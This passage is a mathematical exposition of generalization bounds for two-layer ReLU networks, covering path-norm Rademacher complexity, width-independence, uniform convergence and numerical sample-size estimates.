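Now limit the path norm to $Q$. As before, rescale each neuron so that its hidden weights $w=(b,c)$ satisfy $\|w\|_1=1$, and write $\tilde x=(x,1)$ for the input with an extra coordinate for the bias. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives

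$$\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f_m(x_i)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,S(w_j),\qquad S(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot\tilde x_i).$$

The average of the $|a_j|$ is at most $Q$, so the right-hand side is at most $Q\max_w|S(w)|$. A network reaches this value when its whole norm is on one neuron that maximises $|S(w)|$. For the same limit on the path norm, a class of networks with one neuron therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as a class with a million neurons. The wider networks represent many more functions, but each is a weighted average of single-neuron networks, and an average cannot match the signs better than the best of them.

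Consider the two training inputs 0 and 1 from the earlier example. With path norm at most 1, the pair of outputs lies in the parallelogram with corners $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The largest sum of the outputs multiplied by their random signs is 2 when the signs agree, reached at $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and 1 when they differ, reached at $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The average is 1.5, and dividing by $n=2$ gives a complexity of 0.75 at every width.

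For larger training sets, E and colleagues bound the expected value of $\max_w|S(w)|$ in three steps:

- **The absolute value.** Allow all $w$ with $\|w\|_1\le1$, including zero. The largest values of $S(w)$ and $-S(w)$ are then both non-negative, so their sum is at least $\max_w|S(w)|$. They have the same distribution, because reversing all the signs exchanges them. Dropping the absolute value therefore costs a factor of 2.
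- **The ReLU.** The contraction lemma states that if a function never moves two numbers farther apart, applying it to the outputs of a class cannot raise the Rademacher complexity. The ReLU has this property, so we can replace $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot\tilde x)$ by $w\cdot\tilde x$.
- **The linear function.** Among all $w$ with $\|w\|_1\le 1$, the best match puts the whole weight on one coordinate, with a plus or a minus sign. This leaves the maximum of $2(d+1)$ sums of the form $\pm\sum_i\xi_i\tilde x_{ik}$. Each has $n$ random terms of size at most 1 and is typically no larger than about $\sqrt n$. The largest of $N$ such sums is on average at most $\sqrt{2n\ln N}$.

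Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le 2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d+2)}{n}}.$$

E and colleagues write $\ln(2d)$, which in effect includes the constant coordinate for the bias in the $d$ inputs. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) has $\ln(2d+2)$ in a similar bound that also covers neurons other than ReLUs.

For 60,000 images with 784 pixels and $Q=1$, the bound is about 0.031. With a thousand times as many pixels, it would be about 0.044. The bound is loose on small samples. In the two-point example it is 2.35, while the true complexity is 0.75. The factor of 2 matters little in a two-layer network, but in deep networks the argument is repeated for each layer and such factors multiply. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir developed a way to avoid most of that growth in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*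 (2017).

### Two ways to measure the input weights

The weak dependence on $d$ comes from measuring the weights by their $\ell_1$ norm and the inputs by their largest absolute coordinate. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) notes that its Rademacher bound relies on this pairing.

Weight decay leads instead to a path norm with Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, input weights. Leaving out biases, the best linear match now points in the direction of $\sum_i\xi_ix_i$, and its value is the length of that vector. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so the expected length is at most $\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|_2^2}$. For networks with $\ell_2$ path norm at most $Q_2$, this gives

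$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le\frac{2Q_2}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_2^2}\ \le\ \frac{2Q_2\max_i\|x_i\|_2}{\sqrt n}.$$

The input dimension does not appear in the bound, but the length of an input can grow with the dimension. An image whose 784 pixels are all $+1$ or $-1$ has length 28. The corresponding factor in the $\ell_1$ bound is $\sqrt{2\ln(1568)}\approx3.8$.

The target determines which bound is smaller. If a neuron uses only one pixel, its input weights have the same $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, and the $\ell_1$ bound is smaller by a factor of about seven. If it gives all 784 pixels equal weight, its $\ell_1$ norm is 28 times its $\ell_2$ norm, and the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller by a factor of 3.8. The $\ell_1$ path norm therefore suits targets whose neurons each depend on few inputs. Rescaling the images to length one does not improve the $\ell_2$ bound, because the weights must then be 28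 times as large to represent the same function.

Neyshabur and colleagues also consider other norms for the input weights. For $\ell_p$ norms, their bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ when $p$ is between 1 and 2, but only as $n^{-1/p}$ when $p$ is larger. With $p=4$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples, instead of the four times needed when $p$ is between 1 and 2.

### Comparison with parameter counting

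Older bounds limit capacity through the number of parameters. E and colleagues compare their result with Barron's 1994 bound, in which the squared error is the sum of an approximation error of order $1/m$ and an estimation error of order $md\ln(n)/n$. Widening the network reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error. At the best width, about $\sqrt{n/(d\ln n)}$, the total is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(n)/n}$.

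Apart from the logarithm, this rate in $n$ matches that of the norm-based bound, but it holds only for very narrow networks. Ignoring constants, the best width for 60,000 images with 784 pixels is fewer than three neurons. With seven or more neurons, the estimation error exceeds 1, which is too large to be useful for labels between $-1$ and $1$. Even if we count only neurons, an estimation error of order $m/n$ is uninformative when $m$ exceeds $n$, which is the regime where the minimum-norm guarantee applies.

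Parameter counting can bound the capacity of a narrow network however large its weights are, but a norm-based bound is better for a wide network with small weights.

### Which norms control width

We write the network as a plain sum, $u^\top\mathrm{relu}(Wx)$, where row $j$ of the matrix $W$ holds the input weights $w_j$ of neuron $j$. Its $\ell_2$ path norm is $\sum_j|u_j|\,\|w_j\|_2$. Two common measures of $W$ as a whole are the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

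By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is at most $\|u\|_2\|W\|_F$, so limiting the Frobenius norm and the length of $u$ also limits the path norm. If the spectral norm is limited instead of the Frobenius norm, the path norm can grow with width. For example, if the rows of $W$ are orthonormal, its spectral norm is 1 at every width. With output weights of $1/\sqrt m$, $u$ also has length 1, but the path norm is $\sqrt m$. The table gives the largest possible path norm under several limits.

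| Limit on output weights | Limit on input weights | Largest $\ell_2$ path norm |
|---|---|---|
| $\Vert u\Vert_2\le b$ | Frobenius norm of $W$ at most $B$ | $bB$ |
| $\Vert u\Vert_1\le b$ | each $\Vert w_j\Vert_2\le B$ | $bB$ |
| $\Vert u\Vert_2\le b$ | each $\Vert w_j\Vert_2\le B$ | $bB\sqrt m$ |
| $\Vert u\Vert_2\le b$ | spectral norm of $W$ at most $B$ | $bB\sqrt{\min(m,d)}$ |

Neyshabur and colleagues bounded the capacity of networks when a limit is placed on a norm that combines an $\ell_p$ norm over the weights entering each neuron with an $\ell_q$ norm over the neurons. Their bound does not depend on width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Weight decay, with $p=q=2$, meets this condition with equality. They also showed that when the sum is below 1, sufficiently wide networks with three or more layers can fit arbitrarily many points with arbitrarily small norms.

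A large path norm does not by itself prove that the capacity is large. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, settled the question for the spectral norm. They considered inputs of length at most $b_x$ and asked how many points the networks can shatter with margin $\epsilon$. This means that for every division of the points into two groups, some network's outputs are at least $\epsilon$ above a fixed threshold on one group and at least $\epsilon$ below it on the other. If $\|u\|_2\le b$ and the spectral norm of $W$ is at most $B$, ReLU networks can shatter a number of points of order

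$$\frac{(bBb_x)^2\,m}{\epsilon^2},$$

provided the input dimension is high enough and this number exceeds a minimum size. The number of examples needed to learn such a class in the worst case therefore grows in proportion to the width. Golowich and colleagues had already proved a dependence on width under spectral control, but Vardi and colleagues point out that the earlier construction needs a network with several outputs. It also bounded only the Rademacher complexity, which can be large even when the number of examples needed is not.

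The result is explained by cancellation between positive and negative entries. Suppose each entry of an $m\times m$ matrix is randomly $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. When the matrix multiplies a vector, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so its spectral norm stays near 2 however large $m$ is. Replacing every entry by its absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute, removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt m$, which is 100 for $m=10{,}000$.

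Vardi and colleagues showed that if $B$ instead limits the Frobenius norm, about $(bBb_x/\epsilon)^2$ examples are enough at any width, up to logarithmic factors. This was already known for ReLU networks, and they extended it to any activation function that is zero at zero and has bounded slope, including functions without the ReLU's rescaling property.

Liu and colleagues question the negative result for the spectral norm when size is measured by the path norm. Their view doesn't conflict with that result, because the networks in it can have path norms that grow with the width. For ReLU networks, limiting $\|u\|_2\|W\|_F$ gives the same set of functions as limiting the $\ell_2$ path norm, since the two quantities become equal when each neuron is rescaled so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm.

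A limited path norm is sufficient for a width-free bound but not always necessary, because Vardi and colleagues identified two special cases in which limiting the spectral norm is enough. The first is a very smooth activation function. Their bound covers a smoothed ReLU, but it deteriorates quickly as the bend becomes sharper. With $Bb_x=1$, making the bend three times as sharp as in their basic version raises the sufficient number of examples by a factor of about 45 million. The second case is a convolutional layer, in which all neurons apply the same weights to different patches of the input. The sufficient number of examples then depends on how many patches share an input coordinate, not on the total number of patches.

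These results hold for inputs of any dimension, but fewer examples may be needed when the dimension is low. With a bounded Frobenius norm and fixed $d$, Vardi and colleagues could prove only that networks shatter about $\min\{md,\ (bBb_x/\epsilon)\sqrt d\}$ points. For wide networks with $bBb_x/\epsilon=1{,}000$ and $d=100$, this is about 10,000 points, far below the million or so examples in their upper bound, and they left this gap open.

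### Distance from the initial weights

All the norms so far measure how far the weights are from zero. Gradient training usually starts from random weights, which can already have a large path norm. If each of the $m$ neurons starts with input weights of length one and an output weight of size $1/\sqrt m$, the path norm is $\sqrt m$ before training, or 512 for 262,144 neurons. Training may then move the hidden weights only slightly.

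Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore replace the input weights in the path norm by their distance from the initial weights $w_j^{(0)}$:

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|u_j|\,\bigl\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\bigr\|_2 .$$

Suppose the output weights all equal $1/\sqrt m$ and training moves a single neuron by a distance of 1. Then $\kappa$ is $1/\sqrt m$, whereas earlier bounds used the product of $\|u\|_2$ and the Frobenius distance, which is 1.

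For ReLU networks with one output, output weights of length at most $R_V$ and hidden weights within Frobenius distance $R_W$ of their starting point, Lei and Xie's bound has the form

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\ \lesssim\ \frac{R_V}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{relu}\bigl(w_j^{(0)}\cdot x_i\bigr)^2}\ +\ \frac{\sqrt{\log m}}{n}\,\kappa_{\max}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|_2^2},$$

where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\kappa$ in the class and a doubly logarithmic factor is left out. The double sum accounts for choosing new output weights while the hidden weights stay at their initial values. The term with $\kappa_{\max}$ accounts for moving the hidden weights.

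The argument for a single best neuron no longer removes all dependence on width, because each neuron $j$ starts from a different point and the possible changes in its output therefore form a different class of functions. Lei and Xie divide each class into shells according to how far the weights have moved, doubling the distance from one shell to the next. They then take the maximum over all shells and all $m$ neurons, which introduces the factor $\sqrt{\log m}$. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) had already given a width-independent bound around non-zero initial weights, but only for smooth activation functions.

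Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to a constant and the logarithmic factor when $R_W$ is well above the length of the shortest initial weight vector. The upper bound therefore cannot be improved much for this class of networks.

They describe the dependence on width as logarithmic, but this holds for the double sum only if the initial weights shrink suitably as the network widens. If the initial weights above point in random directions and the inputs have length one, that term is about $\sqrt{m/(2dn)}$. It is only 0.1 for $m = 262{,}144$ neurons, $d = 1{,}024$ pixels and $n = 13{,}007$ examples, but it doubles whenever the width quadruples.

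### Low-rank weights

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. An $m\times d$ matrix of rank $r$ has about $r(m+d)$ free parameters instead of $md$. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses this smaller count to combine parameter counting with norm-based bounds. It focuses on deep networks, where training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank, but its results also cover two-layer networks.

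The Schatten quasi-norm of a matrix with singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$ is $\bigl(\sum_i s_i^p\bigr)^{1/p}$, with $0<p\le 2$. At $p=2$ this is the Frobenius norm. As $p$ approaches zero, $\sum_i s_i^p$ approaches the rank. For small $p$, a matrix with a few large singular values and many tiny ones therefore counts as nearly low-rank.

The proof splits the singular values of each weight matrix at a threshold. Only a few can exceed it, so their part of the matrix has low rank, and a parameter count bounds its capacity. The remaining part has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based argument bounds its capacity. The best threshold balances the two contributions. The bound holds for all values of $p$ at once, so one can choose the most favourable value after training.

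At $p=0$, for a two-layer network with one output and a hidden weight matrix of rank $r$, the gap between population and empirical risk is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(m+d)+m}{n}}$$

up to logarithms. With 1,000 neurons, 784 inputs and rank 10, the numerator is about 19,000, compared with 784,000 hidden weights. For 60,000 examples, the low rank thus turns a useless parameter count into a potentially informative one. With 10,000 neurons, however, the numerator is about 118,000, which again exceeds the number of examples. Choosing a larger $p$ does not remove the width either: even at $p=2$, the bound still contains a power of $m+d$. Low rank can therefore improve the bound for moderately wide networks, but a guarantee for unlimited width still needs a limit on something like the path norm.

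## The complete error bound: sample size and confidence level

The uniform convergence theorem bounds the population risk by combining the upper bound on the minimum-norm estimator's path norm with the bound on Rademacher complexity.

### The uniform convergence theorem

For a predictor chosen before seeing the data, the empirical risk is an average of $n$ independent losses, each with expected value equal to the population risk, so the two risks are probably close. The minimum-norm estimator depends on the training examples, so this argument doesn't apply to it. A uniform convergence theorem avoids the problem by bounding the gap between the two risks for every function in a class at once, including the one that training selects.

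Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and $M$, and that changing a prediction by $t$ changes the loss by at most $Lt$. In the version that E and colleagues use, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, every function $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+2L\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)+4M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The proof bounds the largest gap in the class, $G=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,[R(f)-\hat R_n(f)]$. By the random-sign argument from the previous section, the mean of $G$ is at most twice the average Rademacher complexity of the losses. The contraction lemma bounds that complexity by $L$ times the average Rademacher complexity of the predictions.

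We must still show that $G$ is rarely far above its mean. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, does this by replacing a single training example, which changes the empirical risk of any function by at most $M/n$. The function that originally had the largest gap therefore still has a gap of at least $G-M/n$, so the largest gap cannot fall by more than $M/n$. Reversing the replacement shows that it cannot rise by more than $M/n$ either.

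McDiarmid's inequality, also known as the bounded-differences inequality, applies to any quantity that depends on $n$ independent examples and changes by at most $c_i$ when the $i$-th example changes. It states that the quantity exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. For $G$, each $c_i$ is $M/n$, so

$$\Pr\bigl(G\ge\mathbb{E}[G]+t\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{M^2}\right).$$

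Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $t=M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The confidence parameter appears inside a logarithm because the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially.

To prove the inequality, we reveal the examples one at a time and track the expected final value of $G$. Each example changes this expectation by an amount that lies in an interval of length $M/n$. The $n$ changes largely cancel, so their total is typically of order $M/\sqrt n$, although it could be as large as $M$.

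### The bound for two-layer networks

Let $C$ be the limit on the path norm. Every input coordinate lies between $-1$ and $1$, so a neuron's output is at most $\|b\|_1+|c|$, and the network's output is at most $C$ in absolute value. The labels are at most 1 in absolute value, so the prediction error is at most $C+1$ in absolute value. Half the squared error is then at most $M=(C+1)^2/2$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the prediction equals the error, so the loss has Lipschitz constant $L=C+1$.

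The Rademacher complexity is at most $2C\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$, and an interpolant has zero empirical risk. Substituting these values gives

$$R(\hat\theta_n)\le 4C(C+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}+2(C+1)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

E and colleagues set $C=3\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. This limit depends on the target and not on the training data, so the class is fixed in advance, as the theorem requires. Their main result for two-layer networks gathers the numerical factors into one universal constant $K$. Under the width condition given earlier, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

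$$R(\hat\theta_n)\le K\,\bigl(1+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2\bigr)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The norm appears squared in both terms, for different reasons. In the dimension term, one factor of $C$ measures how flexible the class is, and the other comes from the slope of the squared error, which is larger when predictions can be far from the labels. In the confidence term, the square comes from the largest possible loss. The added 1 accounts for the size of the labels. The factor $\sqrt{\ln(2d)}$ comes from choosing the input coordinate that best matches the random signs.

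### Numbers for 50,000 examples

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 50,000 training examples with 3,072 inputs each. For a calculation at this size, we set $\delta=0.01$ and assume, only for this calculation, that the target has Barron norm 1.

With $C=3$, the dimension term is 0.90 and the confidence term is 0.47, which total about 1.36. Always predicting zero guarantees a risk of at most 0.5, because no label exceeds 1 in absolute value. The bound is therefore useless at this sample size, and it takes about 371,000 examples to bring it below 0.5.

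If the network has at least $n$ neurons, the convex-hull argument allows $C=1$. The two terms are then 0.15 and 0.12, and sum to about 0.27. This bound is better than the guarantee for always predicting zero, but still allows a root-mean-square error of 0.73 on labels between $-1$ and $1$.

A risk of 0.01 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.14. Guaranteeing this risk requires about 930 million examples when the constant in the norm bound is $C=3$ and about 35 million when $C=1$, a reduction by a factor of 26.

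Halving the bound takes four times as many examples, but raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra examples. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ cuts the permitted failure probability by a factor of ten thousand, but raises the required number of examples by only about half when $C=3$, and by about two thirds when $C=1$. With $C=3$, a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs also raises the required number of examples by about half, provided that the target's norm stays the same.

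### Where the constants are loose

Part of the size of the confidence term comes from the version of the theorem that E and colleagues use. Kakade, in *Bounded Differences, Rademacher Averages, and ℓ1 Regularization*, derives the term $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ directly from the bounded-differences inequality. The term in E and colleagues' version is more than eight times as large.

Their version uses the Rademacher complexity on the actual training inputs, which varies from sample to sample and needs its own concentration argument. That argument is unnecessary here because the same complexity bound holds for every set of inputs in the allowed range. Xu and colleagues quote a version that uses the average complexity, and its confidence term is a quarter as large. The remaining factor of two arises because that version allows a loss to change by $2M$, whereas a loss between 0 and $M$ can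 change by at most $M$.

The smaller confidence term lowers the bound for $C=3$ from 1.36 to 0.95. With this term, reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ requires only about 9 percent more examples.

The squared norm is also avoidable. After training, replace every prediction above 1 by 1 and every prediction below $-1$ by $-1$. The labels lie in this range, so clipping never increases an error, and the predictor still fits the training data exactly. Clipping never moves two predictions farther apart, so by the contraction lemma it does not raise the Rademacher complexity. The largest loss and the largest slope are now both 2, whatever the norm, and the bound becomes

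$$8C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

E and colleagues (2018) clip the outputs of penalised networks in this way, and their bound grows roughly linearly with the norm when the width is large. If the target's Barron norm rises from 1 to 10, keeping the bound the same takes about a hundred times as many examples, instead of the roughly 2,500 times implied by the squared norm.

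| Limit on path norm | Version of the bound | Bound at 50,000 examples | Examples for a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C=3$ | E and colleagues' constants | 1.36 | 930 million |
| $C=3$ | smaller confidence term | 0.95 | 450 million |
| $C=3$ | smaller confidence term, clipped outputs | 0.46 | 110 million |
| $C=1$ | E and colleagues' constants | 0.27 | 35 million |
| $C=1$ | smaller confidence term | 0.16 | 13 million |

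Clipping makes no difference when $C=1$, because the outputs already lie between $-1$ and $1$. The dimension term remains in every row and accounts for most of the bound. With $C=1$ it is 0.15, while the smaller confidence term is 0.014. The bound for a predictor chosen before seeing the data would contain only the confidence term, so almost all of the bound here comes from using the training data to select the network.

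### What the confidence parameter covers

In the theorem for two-layer networks, $\delta$ refers only to the draw of the training data. If $\delta=0.01$ and many people each collected 50,000 fresh examples and computed the minimum-norm estimator, we would expect at most 1 percent of their networks to have a risk above the bound. This is different from the probability that a single prediction is wrong, since some predictions may have large errors even when the bound holds, as long as the average loss is small enough.

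The width condition in this theorem does not contain $\delta$, although the proof draws neurons at random. The proof uses the random draw only to show that suitable hidden weights exist, which requires only a positive probability of success. The minimum-norm estimator can use any hidden weights, so its norm is at most that of the network in the proof.

The width condition depends on the training inputs through the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_n$, so a given width may be enough for one training set but not for another. If the inputs violate the condition with probability $p$, the total probability of failure can be as high as $\delta+p$. The convex-hull argument requires only $m\ge n$, whatever the inputs, so it avoids this extra source of failure.

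In a random feature model, training cannot compensate for an unlucky draw of the hidden weights, so the guarantee must allow for a bad sample of either the features or the data. The width condition therefore contains $\delta$. For 50,000 examples, reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raises the required width by about a third.

A failure caused by unlucky features is easier to detect than one caused by unlucky data. Unlucky features can force the output weights to be large, which is visible after training. With unlucky data, the training error is still zero and the norm is still small, so only fresh examples can reveal the problem.

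### From high probability to the average

A bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ does not limit the risk on the remaining training sets. If the risk can never exceed $M$, however, a bound of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ implies an average risk over training sets of at most $\varepsilon+\delta M$. With $C=1$, the largest possible risk is 2, so for $\delta=0.01$ the remaining training sets add at most 0.02 to the bound of 0.27.

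The minimum-norm estimator meets this requirement when the labels are clean and the width is at least $n$. Its path norm is then at most the target's Barron norm on every training set, so its risk never exceeds $(C+1)^2/2$.

Sutherland argues more directly, bounding the average of the largest gap $G$ before introducing $\delta$. An interpolant's risk is at most $G$, so its average risk over training sets is at most the dimension term alone, which is 0.15 for $C=1$.

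Turning a bound on the average risk into a high-probability bound requires another step. Markov's inequality implies only that the risk stays below 100 times its average with 99 percent probability. For $C=1$ this limit is about 15, which is uninformative because the risk cannot exceed 2. The bounded-differences inequality gives the same confidence by adding only 0.014 to the bound on the average.

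When the risk has no upper limit, a high-probability bound may imply nothing about the average. Suppose that the risk exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t$ for every $t\ge1$. With probability $1-\delta$ it is at most $1/\delta$, but its average is infinite because the integral of $1/t$ diverges. A bound that holds for every $\delta$ and grows like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ as $\delta$ shrinks gives a finite average. Minimum-norm fits to noisy labels can behave like the first example. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) found that the absolute error of these fits stays bounded with high probability but diverges on average over training sets.

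Clipping guarantees a finite average when the target is bounded. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, use it to study networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. They bound the probability $\Delta$ that a prediction at a fresh input differs from the target by more than $\tau$. If the target and the clipped prediction both lie between $-F$ and $F$, the mean squared error is at most

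$$\tau^2+4F^2\Delta .$$

With $F=1$, $\tau=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.01$, this is 0.0401, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent of inputs where the error may be large. Here the probability is over fresh inputs rather than training sets, but the reasoning is the same.

The uniform convergence theorem requires a bounded loss, but noise can make the loss unbounded even if the predictions are bounded. For noise whose tails decay rapidly, E and colleagues (2018) cap the loss at a level that grows slowly with $n$, which adds only logarithmic factors to the bound. Their analysis covers networks trained with a path-norm penalty, which need not fit the noise exactly.

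### The meaning of "Monte Carlo rate"

E and colleagues describe their error bound as matching the Monte Carlo rate up to logarithmic terms. A Monte Carlo average of $N$ independent samples, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has a root-mean-square error of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The number of variables affects this error only through $\sigma$. A grid with ten points along each axis, by contrast, needs $10^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. A bound that matches the Monte Carlo rate therefore has an exponent that does not get worse as the dimension grows.

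However, the two rates apply to different quantities. The squared error of a Monte Carlo average falls as $1/N$. In the bound for minimum-norm networks, the squared error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the root-mean-square error falls as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many samples with Monte Carlo, but sixteen times as many examples according to the network bound.

The difference arises because the proof applies sampling theory to the loss, which is already a squared error. The average loss on the training set differs from the population risk by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, just as a Monte Carlo average differs from its expectation. An interpolant has zero training loss, so its risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. Madhow and Wang prove a rate slightly faster than $n^{-1/2}$ for Barron targets with clean labels.

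The dependence on width does follow the Monte Carlo rate for squared error, because the approximating network is itself an average of randomly drawn neurons. The rates in width and sample size appear together in E and colleagues' 2018 bound for penalised networks, which is of order

$$\frac{B^2}{m}+\frac{B}{\sqrt n}$$

apart from logarithms and the confidence term, where $B$ is a norm of the target that is at least 1. For $B=1$ and 50,000 examples, the two terms are equal at a width of about 224. Beyond that, widening the network improves the bound very little.

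### When the target's norm is unknown

We can compute the minimum-norm estimator without knowing $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$, because none of its settings depend on this norm. But we need the norm to evaluate the bound or calculate how many examples would be enough.

A norm-constrained estimator, which minimises the empirical risk subject to a limit on the norm, requires choosing that limit in advance. The network may be unable to represent the target if the limit is too low, and the risk bound is looser than necessary if it is too high.

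A path-norm penalty avoids this choice. E and colleagues' 2018 result holds for any penalty weight of at least $4\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. This minimum depends only on the number of inputs and examples, and is about 0.075 for the 50,000 examples above. The training procedure therefore doesn't require the unknown norm, although the norm still appears in the error bound.

The theorem requires a class chosen before seeing the data, so one cannot set $C$ to the path norm $P$ measured after training. E and colleagues solve this by applying the theorem to infinitely many classes at once, with path norms of at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. They allow the bound for the $k$-th class to fail with probability $\delta/(ck^2)$, where $c=\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and one can use the bound for the smallest class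 that contains the trained network.

With labels and clipped outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the resulting bound on the gap between population and empirical risk is

$$8(P+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\bigl(2c(P+1)^2/\delta\bigr)}{n}} .$$

For $P=1$ and the same data as before, the bound is about 0.33. If the limit $C=1$ had been known in advance, it would be about 0.18. Nearly all the increase comes from replacing $P$ by $P+1$, which allows for rounding the norm up to a whole number. Covering infinitely many classes adds only about 0.005, because the norm enters the confidence term through a logarithm. More closely spaced classes would reduce the increase due to rounding.

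Once the training error is added, this bound holds for any trained network, even if its norm is not minimal. $P$ is at most $\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$ if the optimiser finds the minimum-norm solution, the labels are clean, and the width is at least $n$. Otherwise $P$ may be much larger, and its size is known only after training.

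## When the error falls faster than one over the square root of n

With clean labels, the bound on the minimum-norm estimator's risk improves from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, up to logarithms. The proof of the $1/\sqrt n$ bound uses the steepest slope that the squared error can have, whereas the sharper proof uses the fact that the slope is small wherever the predictions are nearly right. With noisy labels, the improvement over $1/\sqrt n$ for networks trained with a norm penalty or a norm limit is much smaller, and it shrinks as the input dimension grows.

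### Clean labels and small slopes

E and colleagues bound an interpolant's risk by $2(C+1)\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$ plus a confidence term, where $C$ is the limit on the path norm and $C+1$ is the largest possible slope of the loss. The slope equals the prediction error, which is $\sqrt{2\times\text{loss}}$. If the risk is $R$, therefore, a typical slope is only about $\sqrt{2R}$. Substituting this slope and ignoring the confidence term gives

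$$R\le 2\sqrt{2R}\;\mathrm{Rad}_n,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R\le 8\,\mathrm{Rad}_n^2 .$$

The Rademacher complexity is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its square is of order $1/n$. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs and $C=1$, this gives a risk of 0.011, compared with 0.15 for the dimension term in the earlier bound.

This shortcut is not a proof, because a function with a small average loss can still have large errors on a few examples, where the slope is steep. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, make the idea rigorous for non-negative losses that are $H$-smooth, meaning that the slope changes by at most $H$ times the change in the prediction. Half the squared error has $H=1$. They show that, for the functions in the class with empirical risk at most $r$, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most of order $\sqrt{Hr}\,\mathrm{Rad}_n$,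 up to logarithms. This bound shrinks with $r$ and equals $r$ when $r$ is about $H\,\mathrm{Rad}_n^2$.

Let $R^*$ be the smallest population risk in the class and $\hat f$ the function with the smallest empirical risk. Up to constants, logarithms and confidence terms, their bound is

$$R(\hat f)-R^*\ \lesssim\ H\,\mathrm{Rad}_n^2+\sqrt{HR^*}\;\mathrm{Rad}_n .$$

A more detailed version holds for every function in the class at once. For an interpolant $f$ and half the squared error, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

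$$R(f)\le K\left((\ln n)^3\,\mathrm{Rad}_n^2+\frac{b\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $K$ is a numerical constant and $b$ is the most that the loss can change when the prediction changes.

A minimum-norm network with at least $n$ neurons belongs to the class with $C=\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}$. Its risk is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B}^2\,\ln d}{n}+\frac{(1+\|f^*\|_{\mathcal B})^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

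up to powers of $\ln n$. Halving this bound takes roughly twice as many examples instead of four times as many, and the root-mean-square error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, like that of a Monte Carlo average. The confidence parameter now appears as $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, so demanding more confidence does not slow the rate. The norm need not be exactly minimal either. An interpolant with twice the target's norm has a bound at most about four times as large.

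The constants in the proof are so large that this bound is useful only as a statement about rates. For the 50,000 examples above, it exceeds 100,000, although the risk cannot exceed 2. It falls below the $1/\sqrt n$ bound only beyond $10^{20}$ examples. Srebro and colleagues avoid both the logarithms and the large constants for linear predictors trained by stochastic gradient descent, but their argument requires a convex training problem.

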